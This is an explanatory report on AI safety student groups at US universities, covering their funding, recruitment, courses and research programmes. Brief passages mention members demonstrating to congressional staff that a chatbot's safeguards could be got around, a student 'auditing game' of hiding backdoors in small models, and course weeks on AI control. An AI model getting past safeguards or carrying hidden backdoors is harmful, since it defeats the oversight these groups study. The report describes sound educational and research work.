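# AI safety student groups at Berkeley, Georgia Tech, Columbia, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Yale and other US universities

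## How the campus groups began and who pays for them

An AI safety group is a student organisation that teaches, discusses or researches how to prevent serious harm from advanced AI. Most US groups began in 2022 or later. They run reading courses, invite speakers, set up small research projects and point members towards jobs in the field. Much of their teaching is about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Chin and Rodskog (2026), in *Help us launch AI safety university groups by referring potential founders*, counted groups at 37 of the top 100 US universities.

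The standard way into a group is an introductory fellowship, usually an unpaid reading and discussion course of about six to eight weeks. Many of the early groups used AGI Safety Fundamentals, a curriculum that Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI, first compiled in January 2021. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of what people can do.) In the 2022 version, participants spent about two and a half hours a week on readings and exercises, then met for an hour and a half in a cohort of four to six. A facilitator, often another student, led the discussion from a prepared guide. The course required no background in computer science. It began with the basics of machine learning, then covered the case that AI could threaten human survival. Later weeks covered technical proposals such as reward modelling, which trains a system on human judgements of its behaviour, and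 scalable oversight, the supervision of AI on tasks too hard for people to check directly. The course ended with a discussion of careers.

The format was still in use in late summer 2026, when the Virginia AI Security Initiative at the University of Virginia was taking applications for two such courses, one on AI safety and one on AI policy, and offering dinner to anyone who came to hear about them.

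### Out of the effective altruism clubs

Many of the first reading groups met inside clubs for effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. In 2022 Michael Chen, who was involved with Georgia Tech's EA club, counted 16 university groups worldwide with significant AI safety activity, when there were more than 80 EA clubs. His list actually has 17 entries, of which 14 are EA clubs and 11 are in the United States. By that November he put the number of such groups at about 30.

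Chen wanted more campus groups. He argued that universities are full of able people who have not yet chosen a career, and that hardly any of them, even those interested in AI, had heard of AI safety. A general EA club would miss most of them. At Georgia Tech, for example, about 30 of the 33 people who took the course that spring had no earlier contact with the club that ran it. Starting a group could also take little time. A student with no time to teach could spend a couple of hours advertising an online course that organisers in Cambridge ran for anyone, and a student with more time could recruit a few cohorts and lead them in person. After that, a group could help its members learn machine learning, replicate published papers and apply for internships.

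Chen also saw risks. A clumsy organiser could make the subject sound absurd and put off the people the field needed. Worse, students who heard about the economic promise of powerful AI but missed the warnings might go into capabilities work, meaning research that makes AI systems more powerful. He advised organisers to start small, ask experienced organisers for feedback and have somebody read a draft before emailing a whole university. He thought it might be wise to leave "artificial general intelligence" and "existential risk" out of the publicity to look more mainstream. This is ordinary marketing advice, but it also means that some students signed up for a course on cutting-edge machine learning without knowing much about the movement behind it. Critics made a similar point in 2023.

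### From Open Philanthropy to Kairos

Chen sent new organisers who wanted snacks and free books to the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that supports EA clubs. Larger sums came from Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started, now called Coefficient Giving. In July 2023, the Washington Post described Open Philanthropy's new fellowship for student organisers in a report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. The fellowship offered undergraduate leaders up to $80,000 a year, plus up to $14,500 for health insurance and up to $100,000 a year for group expenses. The Post gave neither the average award nor the number of recipients. It was also imprecise about the number of groups, citing about 20 campuses in the United States and Europe in one passage and "dozens" of clubs with Open Philanthropy's support in another.

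Kairos, a nonprofit founded in mid-2024, was the next to pay the organisers. It began by taking over SPAR, which pairs students with research mentors, and a mentoring scheme for group organisers that had developed within the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, an early backer, gave Kairos $886,285 in October 2024, according to Longterm Wiki's *Kairos Project*.

In July 2025 Open Philanthropy closed its university programme and passed the funding of most AI safety groups to Kairos. It said it still considered the groups extremely valuable, but it preferred to move small grant programmes elsewhere when it could and believed that organisers did better with more active support than it had been giving them.

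Kairos's replacement is the Pathfinder Fellowship. Under the terms in *Introducing the Pathfinder Fellowship* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025), each group gets $500 to start with. The organisers then draft a budget with their mentor's help, and longer-term funding is based on that budget. If a group has no legal entity, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a nonprofit, acts as its fiscal sponsor, and the organisers pay for things with a spending-capped card instead of receiving a grant into their own bank accounts. Only select graduate students may get a stipend for their time.

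This offer to undergraduates is very different from the one the Post described, but Covarrubias and Topaz promised groups roughly the same level of funding as before. Both can be true if the promise covers only group expenses, or if Open Philanthropy had already stopped paying undergraduates, but it is unclear from the handover announcements which is the case.

The rest of the package is advice from mentors, who have typically run a group for at least a year. They hold three weekly hour-long calls with a new organiser and then talk every month or two, according to Kairos' *Pathfinder Fellowship*. Applicants must already help lead a group or plan to found one, and Topaz asked that they know enough to explain the main worries about AI to a beginner. Experienced organisers can skip the mentoring and apply only for money. The programme was still running in autumn 2026. Kairos' *Apply for Pathfinder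 Fall '26!* (2026) set a deadline of 28 July and asked each organiser for written answers and a short recording.

The fellowship has also grown quickly. Kairos' *Accelerating AI safety talent at scale* reports 65 fellows at 51 universities in 11 countries in the autumn 2025 round. In 2026 Kairos reported more than 100 organisers a semester, up from 15 at the start, and announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years. Campus groups will get only part of that, since the money also pays for SPAR, workshops, an incubator and a staff that had already grown from three to twelve since January. Kairos plans to have regional organisers each look after several campuses, and to help start new groups at top universities. Chin and Rodskog run one such effort with Kairos' money, looking for students who could found a group but have never considered it.

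So the handover changed who reads the applications and who gives the advice. Most of the money still starts with the same donor.

### The argument over donors

The Post's 2023 report was largely about that donor, Open Philanthropy. The Post reported that it had spent nearly half a billion dollars on a pipeline of people to work against rogue AI, funding think tanks, YouTube channels, prizes, scholarships and student groups. According to the Post, the donor hoped some of these people would join the top companies and press for change from inside.

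Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's ethical AI team, told the paper that the conversation had been "hijacked". She and other AI ethicists held that talk of extinction drew attention away from existing harms, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending and models that scrape artists' work without paying for it. Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who helped to teach a class on human extinction, complained that the movement's online forums worked as a kind of peer review, with authors revising their posts in response to comments, but without academic experts taking part. The plans of Stanford's own student group partly support his complaint, since its founder had written that the group would "avoid targeted outreach to unaligned AI professors". Edwards and a colleague had themselves received more than $1.5 million from Open Philanthropy for a research initiative at Stanford. He thought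 an AI takeover impossible for another 20 or 30 years, but ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room to think about AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that harms like algorithmic racism deserve a robust response, and that these harms and the larger risks both arise when AI systems fail to behave as their programmers intended. Too few others were working on the theoretical risks, partly because people found them speculative, so the foundation had picked those. Levine said pandemics had also looked theoretical until the coronavirus.

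The point about neglect is a fair answer to the charge of speculation. The point about a common root is weaker. It may fit the mortgage algorithm, but a company that trains a model on artists' work without paying them has got what it intended. Levine's reply also doesn't address Edwards's worry about who checks the ideas, or how it affects a student club when a single foundation can pay its leader $80,000 a year. Pathfinder's terms have since removed most of the pay problem for undergraduates.

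Criticism of the wider movement grew much louder in 2026 and came from opposite directions. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Critics called the attack a distraction from growing public concern about AI. *INVESTIGATION* (Wang, 2026), in the conservative student paper The Stanford Review, alleged that a network of EA-linked funders, nonprofits and political committees had set out to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Three weeks later, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* (Williams, 2026) accused the movement of being too close to AI companies to restrain them. These disputes are about the movement and its money, and they involve student clubs only as recipients.

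Chen's old worry about capabilities applies directly to the groups. Bergal (2026), in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, argued that recruiting and training people is among the most useful things anyone can do about AI risk. She works on the Coefficient Giving team that pays for much of this work. She granted that it can misrepresent ideas, alienate possible allies or empower people who do damage, but judged the benefits much larger. One reader asked how many recruits end up speeding AI along. Another used invented numbers to argue that the ratio of capabilities to safety researchers can shift towards safety even if half the recruits go into capabilities. If there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 people to each side, the ratio falls from ten to one to seven to one.

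That works only if the ratio of safety to capabilities researchers is what matters. A commenter on Kairos's funding announcement suggested that it may not be. In the commenter's example, the current pace of progress needs one safety researcher for every nine capabilities researchers, and plenty of people want the capabilities jobs because they pay well. Safety researchers would then be in short supply, and training more of them could let the companies go faster. A student group organiser answered that Kairos screens for people who care about the outcome, supports policy work as well as technical research, and gets its students to ask whether they should work at the AI companies at all. The commenter was not satisfied and wanted a serious programme to encourage people to leave jobs where they were making things worse.

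The available figures are for MATS, a different kind of programme that trains aspiring safety researchers. In one analysis, MATS found that 1.4% of its alumni were working on capabilities. In a reply, someone who seems to be from MATS gave a less favourable ratio of eight safety jobs to every capabilities job. Nobody in either discussion gave a comparable figure for student groups.

### What the 2023 survey can show

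Supporters of the groups often rely on a 2023 survey of people working on catastrophic risks. Chin and Rodskog wrote that university groups were the most common influence on respondents' careers. Open Philanthropy ran the survey itself, and Bergal published the figures. Respondents listed, without prompting, the four things that had most shaped their path. Of 329 people, 82 (25%) named a university group. The next most common answers were the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours (66), effective altruism conferences (38) and the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk (37).

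The claim is therefore accurate, but university groups rank first partly because of how the team sorted the answers, a process Bergal calls somewhat subjective. The team counted clubs at all universities as one category but listed each author separately. Yudkowsky, the philosophers William MacAskill, Peter Singer, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, and the blogger Scott Alexander were mentioned 101 times in total. Some respondents may have named more than one of them, so the number of people may be lower, but a single "reading" category could plausibly have ranked first.

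The choice of respondents matters more. The sample mixed employees of AI companies, staff of safety organisations and early-career people who looked promising. Bergal's team found them ad hoc, partly through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and the respondents knew that the survey came from a major funder of those organisations. Bergal acknowledges both problems. The sample also included only people who were already in the field or likely to enter it, so the survey could not measure how many students went through a group and then did something else, or how many of the 82 would have entered the field anyway.

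Another limitation is that the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, when Chen could find only 16 or 17 groups doing much on AI safety, nearly all of them EA clubs. Bergal says that many more people came to the field through effective altruism before 2023 than do now. So most of those 82 answers probably refer to EA clubs, and the result may not apply to an AI safety group that opens in 2026.

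Kairos has newer but rougher evidence. It searched its records with an AI agent, checked the results by hand and found around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations after one of its programmes. It believes it deserves credit for a large fraction of them, based on surveys before and after the programmes and the fact that many had not dealt with any other organisation in the field. The total covers SPAR and the other programmes as well as Pathfinder, and Kairos did not say how many of the 80 had come through a campus group.

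## Georgia Tech and Berkeley: the two best-documented groups

Georgia Tech's group has published figures about its members for two academic years running. Berkeley's group has published less about itself, but it started SPAR, the research programme that Kairos later took over.

### How Georgia Tech's initiative began

The effective altruism club at Georgia Tech, then less than a year old, ran AGI Safety Fundamentals for 33 people from February to April 2022. After the course, about 15 of them planned to work in AI safety. This count dates from soon after the course, so it is better evidence of interest than of careers.

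In April 2026 Georgia Tech credited Gaurav Sett, by then a doctoral student at the RAND School of Public Policy, with founding the AI Safety Initiative in 2022, without mentioning the club. Both accounts could be right if the club's course attracted the first interested students and Sett then set up a separate organisation for them. A separate organisation would have made sense, since so few of those students had any earlier tie to the club. But this is an inference, and it is unclear whether Sett took the course or belonged to the club.

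Yixiong Hao, a computer science student, was co-director by the 2024-25 academic year. He still held the post in April 2026, alongside Rocio Perales Valdes, a second-year computer science student. They had a board of ten. Hao told the university that he could do little about AI risk directly in the next three to five years and had "higher leverage in convincing smart people to work on neglected problems".

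### Who applies and who stays

Most of that convincing starts with the introductory fellowship. In 2024-25 it drew over 160 applications and filled 16 cohorts of six to eight students, according to *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, by Yixiong and Parv. (Parv ran the group's collaborations.) That makes 96 to 128 participants. Fewer than 20% of them became engaged members, so the fellowship produced at most about 25 that year, and perhaps fewer than 20. But more than 90% of the organisers and engaged members had taken part in the fellowship.

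The following year the group added a policy track, and Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative published a fuller count. The acceptance rates below are calculated from the initiative's figures.

| Round | Applications | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Accepted for in-person cohorts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall 2025, technical | 150 | about 58 | 39% | 28 |
| Fall 2025, policy | 94 | about 22 | 23% | 5 |
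| Spring 2026, technical | 88 | 68 | 77% | 50 |
| Spring 2026, policy | 27 | 21 | 78% | 11 |

The group was much less selective in the spring because it had less than half as many applicants as in the fall for a similar number of places (89, compared with about 80). The organisers think they lost several excellent people in the fall because they had no room. Over the whole year, applications to the technical track rose by almost half to 238, but it had about as many places as the year before (126), so the growth in places came from the policy track.

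Yixiong and Parv had planned to concentrate on graduate students because, they argued, a first-year undergraduate needs at least two years to become useful, while most graduate students only have to change what they research. Fall admissions to the technical track seem to reflect this plan. The group accepted 27% of undergraduate applicants and 53% of master's applicants. In the spring it accepted 76% of both. Doctoral applicants had dropped from 20 to 6, so the organisers had to admit many undergraduates, who filled 38 of the 68 places.

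The organisers found that technical cohorts ended at about 50% of their starting size and policy cohorts at 85%. If everyone the group accepted turned up at the beginning, roughly 63 technical and 37 policy fellows remained at the end.

The organisers want to prioritise in-person cohorts because they find it easier to keep people engaged that way. Their figures don't clearly support this. Nearly two thirds of the policy fellows were online, against 38% of the technical fellows, yet attendance held up better in the policy cohorts. The subject or the smaller cohorts may explain the difference, and the group has not broken down attendance by format. It may also start technical cohorts at 10 to 12 people so that five or six remain, move the readings into the meeting because fellows weren't doing them at home, and spend more time on why AI safety matters and less on technical papers.

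A hackathon may have been a more efficient way to recruit. The group ran an AI safety track at Georgia Tech's main AI hackathon, asking teams to build tests of what language models can do and how they fail. Yixiong counted 16 entries from about 50 people, but only six entries were solid, since teams could enter multiple tracks. About half of the people who submitted entries later took the fellowship or became engaged members. That isn't directly comparable with the 20% for the fellowship, because signing up for the fellowship counts as a success here. But these students had come to write software, and most knew nothing about AI safety.

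### What comes after the course

The group has struggled much more with the next step. In March 2025 it set up self-study cohorts around the materials of ARENA, a programme that teaches the engineering skills alignment research needs. Members worked through the exercises, kept each other to a schedule and could ask for a mentor. Eight people, most of whom planned to become full-time safety researchers, had joined when Yixiong and Parv wrote their report. The two thought it was too early to judge the cohorts, but online attendance was already poor, and they hoped that meeting in person with food and bubble tea would help.

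It didn't help enough. Of the roughly 40 people who joined, only two still work with the group. Some of the others may have learned a lot and gone elsewhere, but the group doesn't report on that. The organisers ended the cohorts in 2025-26, concluding that nobody can run a demanding curriculum with so little contact. The group now offers self-contained workshops of two or three hours instead, including one on AI security that drew 22 fellows. The organisers believe that motivated people get about as much from these workshops, which take far fewer resources. They may be right, but the cohorts are a weak comparison because they retained so few people.

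Research projects went somewhat better. The organisers suggested ideas, sorted students into teams and mentored them. They expect two of the six projects to produce something publishable, and both took far longer than planned. Participants and managers said they had no time. The organisers also blame their recruitment method, because students could agree to join a project and slack off later without consequence.

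The organisers then tried leaving more to the students. Fellows read SPAR's list of projects, picked mentors whose work they liked, proposed follow-up ideas and tried them out for a week or two. The organisers offered to help them approach outside mentors. No fellow went on to pursue a project independently. The organisers call this an unsolved problem but also wonder whether it needs solving, since anyone who is going to contribute to the field must at some point act without being pushed. That argument has some merit, but it could be used to excuse almost any failure to support beginners.

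### Fewer members and more conversations

The organisers decided to spend their time on a few committed people. They think people need frequent contact, not just blogs and talks, before they change career plans, and that one-to-one meetings are the tool student groups neglect most. The leaders now hold about four of these meetings a week with newcomers. An experienced organiser also meets each new organiser for 15 to 30 minutes every week or two. Prospective organisers do a two-week trial of practical work, which is a better test than an interview of whether they answer messages and finish tasks. When the leaders spot promising people, they refer them to programmes, recommend them for projects and pay for trips. In 2025-26 they took people to Washington and to a research conference in Berkeley.

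The evidence for the meetings is three success stories, which the organisers picked afterwards. In one, a student had dinner with Hao on a Tuesday, became an organiser over the following week and is now chief of staff at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. At four meetings a week, two semesters of 15 weeks would give about 120 meetings, and it is unclear what the others led to. The new approach is also in some tension with the group's advice on admissions, which says that groups should run more cohorts because selection is noisy. If the organisers can't reliably tell from an application who will do well, they should be careful about deciding early who deserves most of their attention.

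Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative says more than 15 members have gone into paid fellowships or full-time roles since its previous report. They went to MATS, METR, Anthropic's fellowship, Meta's alignment team, the Georgia House of Representatives and the American Enterprise Institute, among others. That is a lot for a student club with 50 to 100 active members, though the total combines temporary fellowships with permanent jobs.

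The group did not necessarily cause the placements. The organisers say that almost everyone who won a competitive fellowship or seems likely to stay in the field had shown an interest in AI safety early on. These students then got the referrals, the trips and the leaders' time. If the group is good at spotting students who would have succeeded anyway, its results would look much the same even if its help made no difference.

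One former participant wrote under the report that the group had played a substantial role in introducing them to the subject, which they now work on full time. A doctoral student told the university that the fellowship had helped him apply to MATS. These accounts make it hard to believe that the group has no effect, but they come from people who succeeded. In fall 2025 the group rejected about 164 applications, some from people its organisers considered excellent. It could better test its effect by finding out how many of those applicants entered the field without it.

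### Congress, policy and the professors

The group's policy work grew quickly in 2025. At an exhibition in Washington in February, members showed congressional staff that users could get around the safeguards of a widely used chatbot. Yixiong and Parv valued the trip largely because it gave the group credibility on campus and revived interest in governance there. About a dozen members also spent roughly three weeks answering two federal requests for comment on national AI plans. That work brought in public policy students and faculty for the first time and led to a standing working group. When the policy fellowship opened in the fall, 38 of its 94 applicants were not students.

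Professors were harder to win over. The group struggled for years to offer research because no faculty member was actively interested in AI safety. It ran a war game about advanced AI that attracted senior faculty, though they found the scenario ridiculous. By 2026 the leaders had met about eight new professors one to one. More than six faculty members had promised verbally to contribute to a research centre, and the dean of computing had approved the idea. The group also got a free conference room. Georgia Tech counted 13 papers by members at leading conferences over two years, so the more experienced members were finding ways to do research. But the organisers complained in 2026 that too few professors work on AI safety to supervise the students who finish the fellowship.

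The group opened its next year with a kickoff, which it advertised as *AISI Fall Kickoff* (2026), on 3 September.

### Berkeley's answer to the shortage of mentors

The Berkeley AI Safety Initiative for Students, or BASIS, had run into the same shortage three years earlier. In their account of its early work, the organisers don't identify the founders or give a founding date, but they mention that their reading group began in fall 2022. Berkeley's effective altruism club already had AI safety activities that year, so BASIS may have started much as Georgia Tech's group seems to have, but that is a guess.

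BASIS teaches beginners through a DeCal, Berkeley's name for a course that students design and teach. Its organisers thought that introductory courses had spread to many campuses, but that next steps for strong students who had finished one were less common. Other groups had tried small research programmes and run out of mentors and organisers' time. MATS took mostly established researchers as mentors. The BASIS organisers believed that graduate students and MATS participants also had good project ideas and would gladly supervise a team of undergraduates if someone else handled the paperwork.

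In spring 2023 it tested this with 12 researchers and 38 participants. It took the name SPAR and much of the material from a programme Stanford's group already ran, and drew on another at Oxford. A few weeks before the semester, the organisers wrote to researchers around Berkeley, asked what skills each project needed and let the mentors choose their students. According to SPAR (2023), mentors took 17 of 34 applicants from Berkeley and 21 of 62 from elsewhere. Berkeley students had an advantage because mentors saw their applications first. They could also earn academic credit through Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist who advised the group. Anyone who had not yet studied AI safety had to take the DeCal at the same time.

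BASIS (2023) listed 11 projects. In one, Marius Hobbhahn, then at a Max Planck research school, had students play an "auditing game" on small models, in which one side hides a flaw and the other tries to find it. The flaw might be a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour when a particular input appears. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic offered a project in which students worked on open-source software to learn research engineering skills. Because the programme combined research with training, judging it by papers alone would miss some of what the mentors intended.

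The organisers described several problems. They had begun planning only about a month before the semester, and one of them had expected three to five projects. One person did most of the work, much of which was passing emails between applicants and mentors. Students had about a week to apply, and some who liked the idea had already committed their time to other things. The organisers mostly left the projects alone once they were running, which saved effort but made it hard to tell when one was going wrong. They also couldn't promptly repay students for computing costs, because they had decided not to apply for money after hearing that similar programmes had failed to get any.

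BASIS received money through a $227,000 grant to UC Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy recommended for the group's education, research and policy work. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, lists the grant without a date or duration. It probably came before July 2025, when Open Philanthropy closed its university programme.

### SPAR outgrows the campuses

BASIS ran SPAR's fall 2023 round together with the Georgia Tech and Stanford groups. The first wave of 18 projects that semester was mostly about alignment, and Sett asked for more governance and engineering projects in his call for a second wave. By the summer 2024 round, a small team outside the university groups was running SPAR and had begun to admit people who weren't students. Kairos took over with the spring 2025 round, as SPAR (2024) had announced the previous autumn.

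The programme then grew fast. It showed more than 40 projects at an online event in May 2025, and SPAR (2025) offered over 80 for the fall, with room for more than 200 participants. *SPAR Spring 2026* (Covarrubias and Topaz, 2025) announced more than 130 projects, including the first on biosecurity. The final list had 137, about twelve times as many as at Berkeley three years before. In January Kairos said this would probably be the only round until the fall. It is unclear whether a fall 2026 round took place.

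Participants now work remotely for three months, 5 to 20 hours a week, and can be undergraduates or mid-career professionals. SPAR promises in *Research program for AI risks* that most projects lead to a paper or preprint co-authored by participants. That is a much higher rate than Georgia Tech's two in six, as one would expect when professional researchers choose the students and set the topics.

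SPAR's success, though, has brought the old problem back for the clubs that built it. Yixiong and Parv complained that it filled up with applicants almost at once. BASIS went back to organising its own projects. Its *Fall 2024 Projects* (2024) lists five, most requiring at least eight to ten hours a week, and outside mentors again chose the students. To limit the mentors' workload, the organisers planned to send each application to no more than two of them. BASIS has also expanded into policy with a reading fellowship in fall 2025, adapted from the Harvard group's syllabus. It starts with how neural networks work and why they matter to national security, then turns to catastrophic risks.

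An organiser at the University of Chicago, replying to Yixiong and Parv, argued that campus groups should aim to serve the students SPAR is likely to reject. The organiser wrote that an impressive first-year with no research experience has little chance of getting in, and that a first project at the club could bring that student into the field about a year sooner. The whole path would still take three years or more, so the argument depends on AI not becoming dangerous before then. The organiser thought there was probably enough time, but admitted to being biased.

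SPAR says that many of its participants had never done research before, but it can accept many beginners and still turn most of them away. Georgia Tech's organisers had a different objection. Fewer than 5% of the new undergraduates who came to them wanting to do research had no exposure to research, so they preferred to keep places for the best students and help them publish their first AI safety paper. If that figure is typical, the Chicago plan would reach very few people at Georgia Tech. But the figure covers only students who approached the organisers, so it leaves out beginners who never did because they assumed research was for other people.

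## Columbia, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon, Yale and Washington

None of the groups at these five universities has published anything like Georgia Tech's yearly counts. Their websites and event notices show what they offer, but rarely how many people came or what those people did next. Only the Yale group has a founder on record.

### Columbia

AI safety teaching at Columbia seems to have started in Columbia University Effective Altruism (CUEA), a club that wrote its own eight-week syllabus. The syllabus is undated, but the club probably used it in 2022, because its newest readings are from that year and its example of a modern AI system is GPT-3.

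The first four weeks were mostly reading. Participants began with what AGI is, when it might arrive and why it might be dangerous. They then spent a week on outer alignment, the problem of giving a system an objective that captures what people want. The third week covered seven proposals for building safe AI and inner alignment, the problem that a system may learn a goal in training that differs from the objective its designers set. The organisers warned that the proposals could be hard to tell apart and suggested writing a sentence or two on each. The fourth week covered governance and interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a neural network.

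Participants spent the other four weeks on their own projects. They wrote a half-page proposal with a plan for each week, and anyone who wrote a full page could ask for a professional researcher's comments. The organisers expected a project to take 10 to 15 hours. That is too little for serious research, but they mainly wanted people to practise contributing to the field after a month of discussing other people's ideas.

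Rohan Subramani and Berkan Ottlik ran an Advanced AI Safety Fellowship over one summer, probably also in 2022, for people who had already taken an introductory course, knew some machine learning and were seriously considering a career in AI safety. The group met for three hours a week and chose each topic a week ahead. The organisers had no room for outsiders, so they put their agendas and readings online and invited people elsewhere to follow along. Subramani asked anyone interested to leave a comment so they could find partners. Nobody did, though some may have written to him privately.

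It is unclear who founded the Columbia AI Alignment Club (CAIAC), or when. Columbia had an AI safety group by July 2023, according to the Post report that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted. Rohan Subramani writes on his website that he helped run both CAIAC and the effective altruism club. Because the two clubs shared a leader, one probably grew out of the other. According to the Foresight Institute's *Rohan Subramani*, he later founded Aether, a research lab that works on the safety of AI agents, and is now a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving. That foundation supplies most of the student groups' money.

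CAIAC's own log, *News*, has 20 entries for 2025 and gives a good idea of how a group spends its year. The leaders held their first meeting on 28 February. In March they hosted a talk on interpretability, started research groups and travelled to a symposium on advanced AI at the University of Chicago. In April, the busiest month, members spent a weekend in the Massachusetts woods at a workshop that the Harvard and MIT groups ran, with speakers from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR. Chris Wiggins, a Columbia professor and chief data scientist of the New York Times, spoke to the club about AI safety in the press. The club held a dinner to thank the ten facilitators of its spring courses, and then attended a social with students from Harvard, MIT, Brown, Tufts and Boston University.

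In June, CAIAC members at Columbia began working through the ARENA engineering course together and planned to cover interpretability, reinforcement learning and evaluations over the summer. CAIAC did not record how many people finished, but almost everyone who joined similar cohorts at Georgia Tech dropped out. In late August, Kairos invited the club to OASIS, an event with speakers from AI companies, safety research organisations and Kairos. New fellowships started on 22 September, and in November students with research experience explained how to get into AI governance.

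Eight of the 20 entries are socials, including the November discussion, which the club also labelled a social. This probably makes the club look less serious than it was, since clubs rarely post news about routine reading group meetings. The log's coverage of the research groups has a bigger gap. CAIAC presents research on catastrophic risks as its main purpose, ahead of its reading groups, but the log has no entries about the research after the day it started.

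CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship* describes small reading groups that meet for two hours a week over a free meal and have no homework. The effective altruism club had expected at least two hours of work between meetings.

The course content has changed too. A participant who posts as pranmod01 (2025) kept notes on all eight weeks of the autumn 2025 course. The group started with alignment and training on human feedback, then covered goals that generalise badly, forecasts of AI capabilities, and interpretability. In the fifth week it discussed control, meaning safeguards intended to work even if an AI system acts against its users. The last three weeks covered scalable oversight, testing models for dangerous behaviour, and careers. By 2025 students could read about experiments on existing systems. The older syllabus gave more time to broad proposals for building a safe AGI, and control and model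 testing were not among its main topics.

The policy course has the same format. CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship* lists questions such as how regulators can audit the most advanced AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and whether changes to computer hardware could stop irresponsible actors from building powerful AI. The course has attracted students of law, public policy and political science as well as technical subjects. Applicants need no experience, whereas the technical course assumes they know the basics of machine learning.

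Campus security keeps outsiders away from both courses during term. The club has more freedom in summer, and it moved its most recent programme to Collider, an AI safety hub in Lower Manhattan. CAIAC offered a Saturday paper club with brunch there and particularly encouraged people from outside Columbia to apply. The organisers gave no year, but they recommended the spring 2026 reading list as preparation, so this was almost certainly summer 2026. The latest event with an exact date is a social on 3 February 2026.

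### Princeton

Princeton AI Alignment also started with a reading group. In an early profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, the organization said it had run a course on the fundamentals and wanted to add a paper-reading group, a research fellowship, hackathons and retreats. The profile names no founders and gives no date.

The group opened the academic year on 9 September 2023 with a talk by Richard Ngo, who had compiled AGI Safety Fundamentals. Ngo introduced the alignment problem, and the organisers presented their plans for the semester. Princeton University's *Princeton AI Alignment Introduction Event* lists introductory seminars on alignment and on governance, weekly paper-reading groups and socials.

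Princeton AI Alignment's seminars lasted eight weeks. Its advanced reading group required some knowledge of machine learning, but members did not need to have taken the introductory seminar. Students who wanted to do research could ask the organisers to find them a mentor. The group also sent members to outside competitions, such as 48-hour research hackathons and a contest with $500,000 in prizes for tests of AI safety. When it reopened applications in February 2024, the notice mentioned only the alignment seminar and the advanced group, so the governance seminar may not have run that spring.

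The only leader on record is James Zhang, who graduated in computer science in 2025 and also led the entrepreneurship club. According to the ERA Fellowship's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* (2025), he spent the summer after graduation researching emergency responses to risks from advanced AI. He was then due to go to Tsinghua University in Beijing as a Schwarzman Scholar, focusing on US-China cooperation on AI safety, before returning to Princeton for a master's degree with Professor Peter Henderson. The groups hope to encourage careers like this, but leaders are the members most likely to have them. Zhang's biography also doesn't give the years he ran the group.

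Since Zhang's graduation, the main evidence of Princeton AI Alignment's activity has been its website. In the 2025 version, the group wrote that AI would "soon radically transform our society" and that experts expected major progress, perhaps to human-level intelligence, within a lifetime. By February 2026 it had replaced this with a more careful explanation of how small failures can compound as systems become more capable and act more independently. It had also renamed the advanced reading group a fellowship and added project teams to its list of activities. Both versions describe hands-on workshops as "coming soon" and list OpenAI and Anthropic as places where members have gone to work, without giving numbers or roles. Somebody was clearly still looking after the group, but no dated event from 2026 confirms that the seminars took place.

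Two other Princeton activities are easy to confuse with the student group. The Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar is a series of research talks that was scheduling speakers for early 2024. Five Princeton professors, including Henderson, organised it with Dawn Song of Berkeley and a student team led by Yangsibo Huang. Envision is a much broader student-led conference on technology, policy and ethics. One visitor to the February 2025 conference told The Daily Princetonian (2025) that he had learned about AI in environmental and industrial policy. Rutgers University–Camden's *Student Researchers Present at Princeton University* (2026) reported that Rutgers students presented work on AI and human rights there a year later. Princeton students were therefore organising AI events in early 2026, but Envision isn't evidence that the alignment group was organising any.

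### Carnegie Mellon

The founders and founding date of the Carnegie AI Safety Initiative (CASI) are also missing from the record. In an undated early profile, CASI described itself as a student group for learning about the alignment problem and contributing to research on it. Its first firmly dated activity is a course that Lawrence Feng led in spring 2025.

The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) was an eight-week programme of two-hour sessions with, as at Columbia, no preparation. Feng based the reading list partly on a course by BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches AI safety online. He posted agendas for five Fridays:

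- 7 February: what AI, AGI and AI safety are
- 14 February: alignment, and training models on human feedback
- 14 March: scalable oversight
- 21 March: robustness, control, and "unlearning", which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model after training
- 28 March: mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a model

There are eight Fridays from the first date to the last, so three sessions in the middle either had no posted agenda or did not happen. One of them may have covered technical governance, the only subject in Feng's outline that doesn't appear in the five agendas. The topics follow nearly the same order as in Columbia's course the following autumn, though Columbia covered interpretability earlier and spent a whole week on careers.

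The Carnegie Mellon AI Safety Initiative (CASI) has since expanded its programmes for members. Its website lists introductory courses in alignment and governance, an advanced reading group for people who have finished one of them, and a seminar with outside speakers. It also has two research programmes. Students in the Research Fellowship explore their own ideas and look for collaborators, while Research Scholars work on a defined project under an experienced doctoral student. Georgia Tech's experience suggests that the Research Scholars programme will produce more, but CASI has published no results for either.

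In 2026 the group also began to address people outside the university. Edward Friedman, a first-year computer science student on its executive board, helps run the introductory technical groups. He writes that he is also working on ways to engage the public on regulation and threats from AI.

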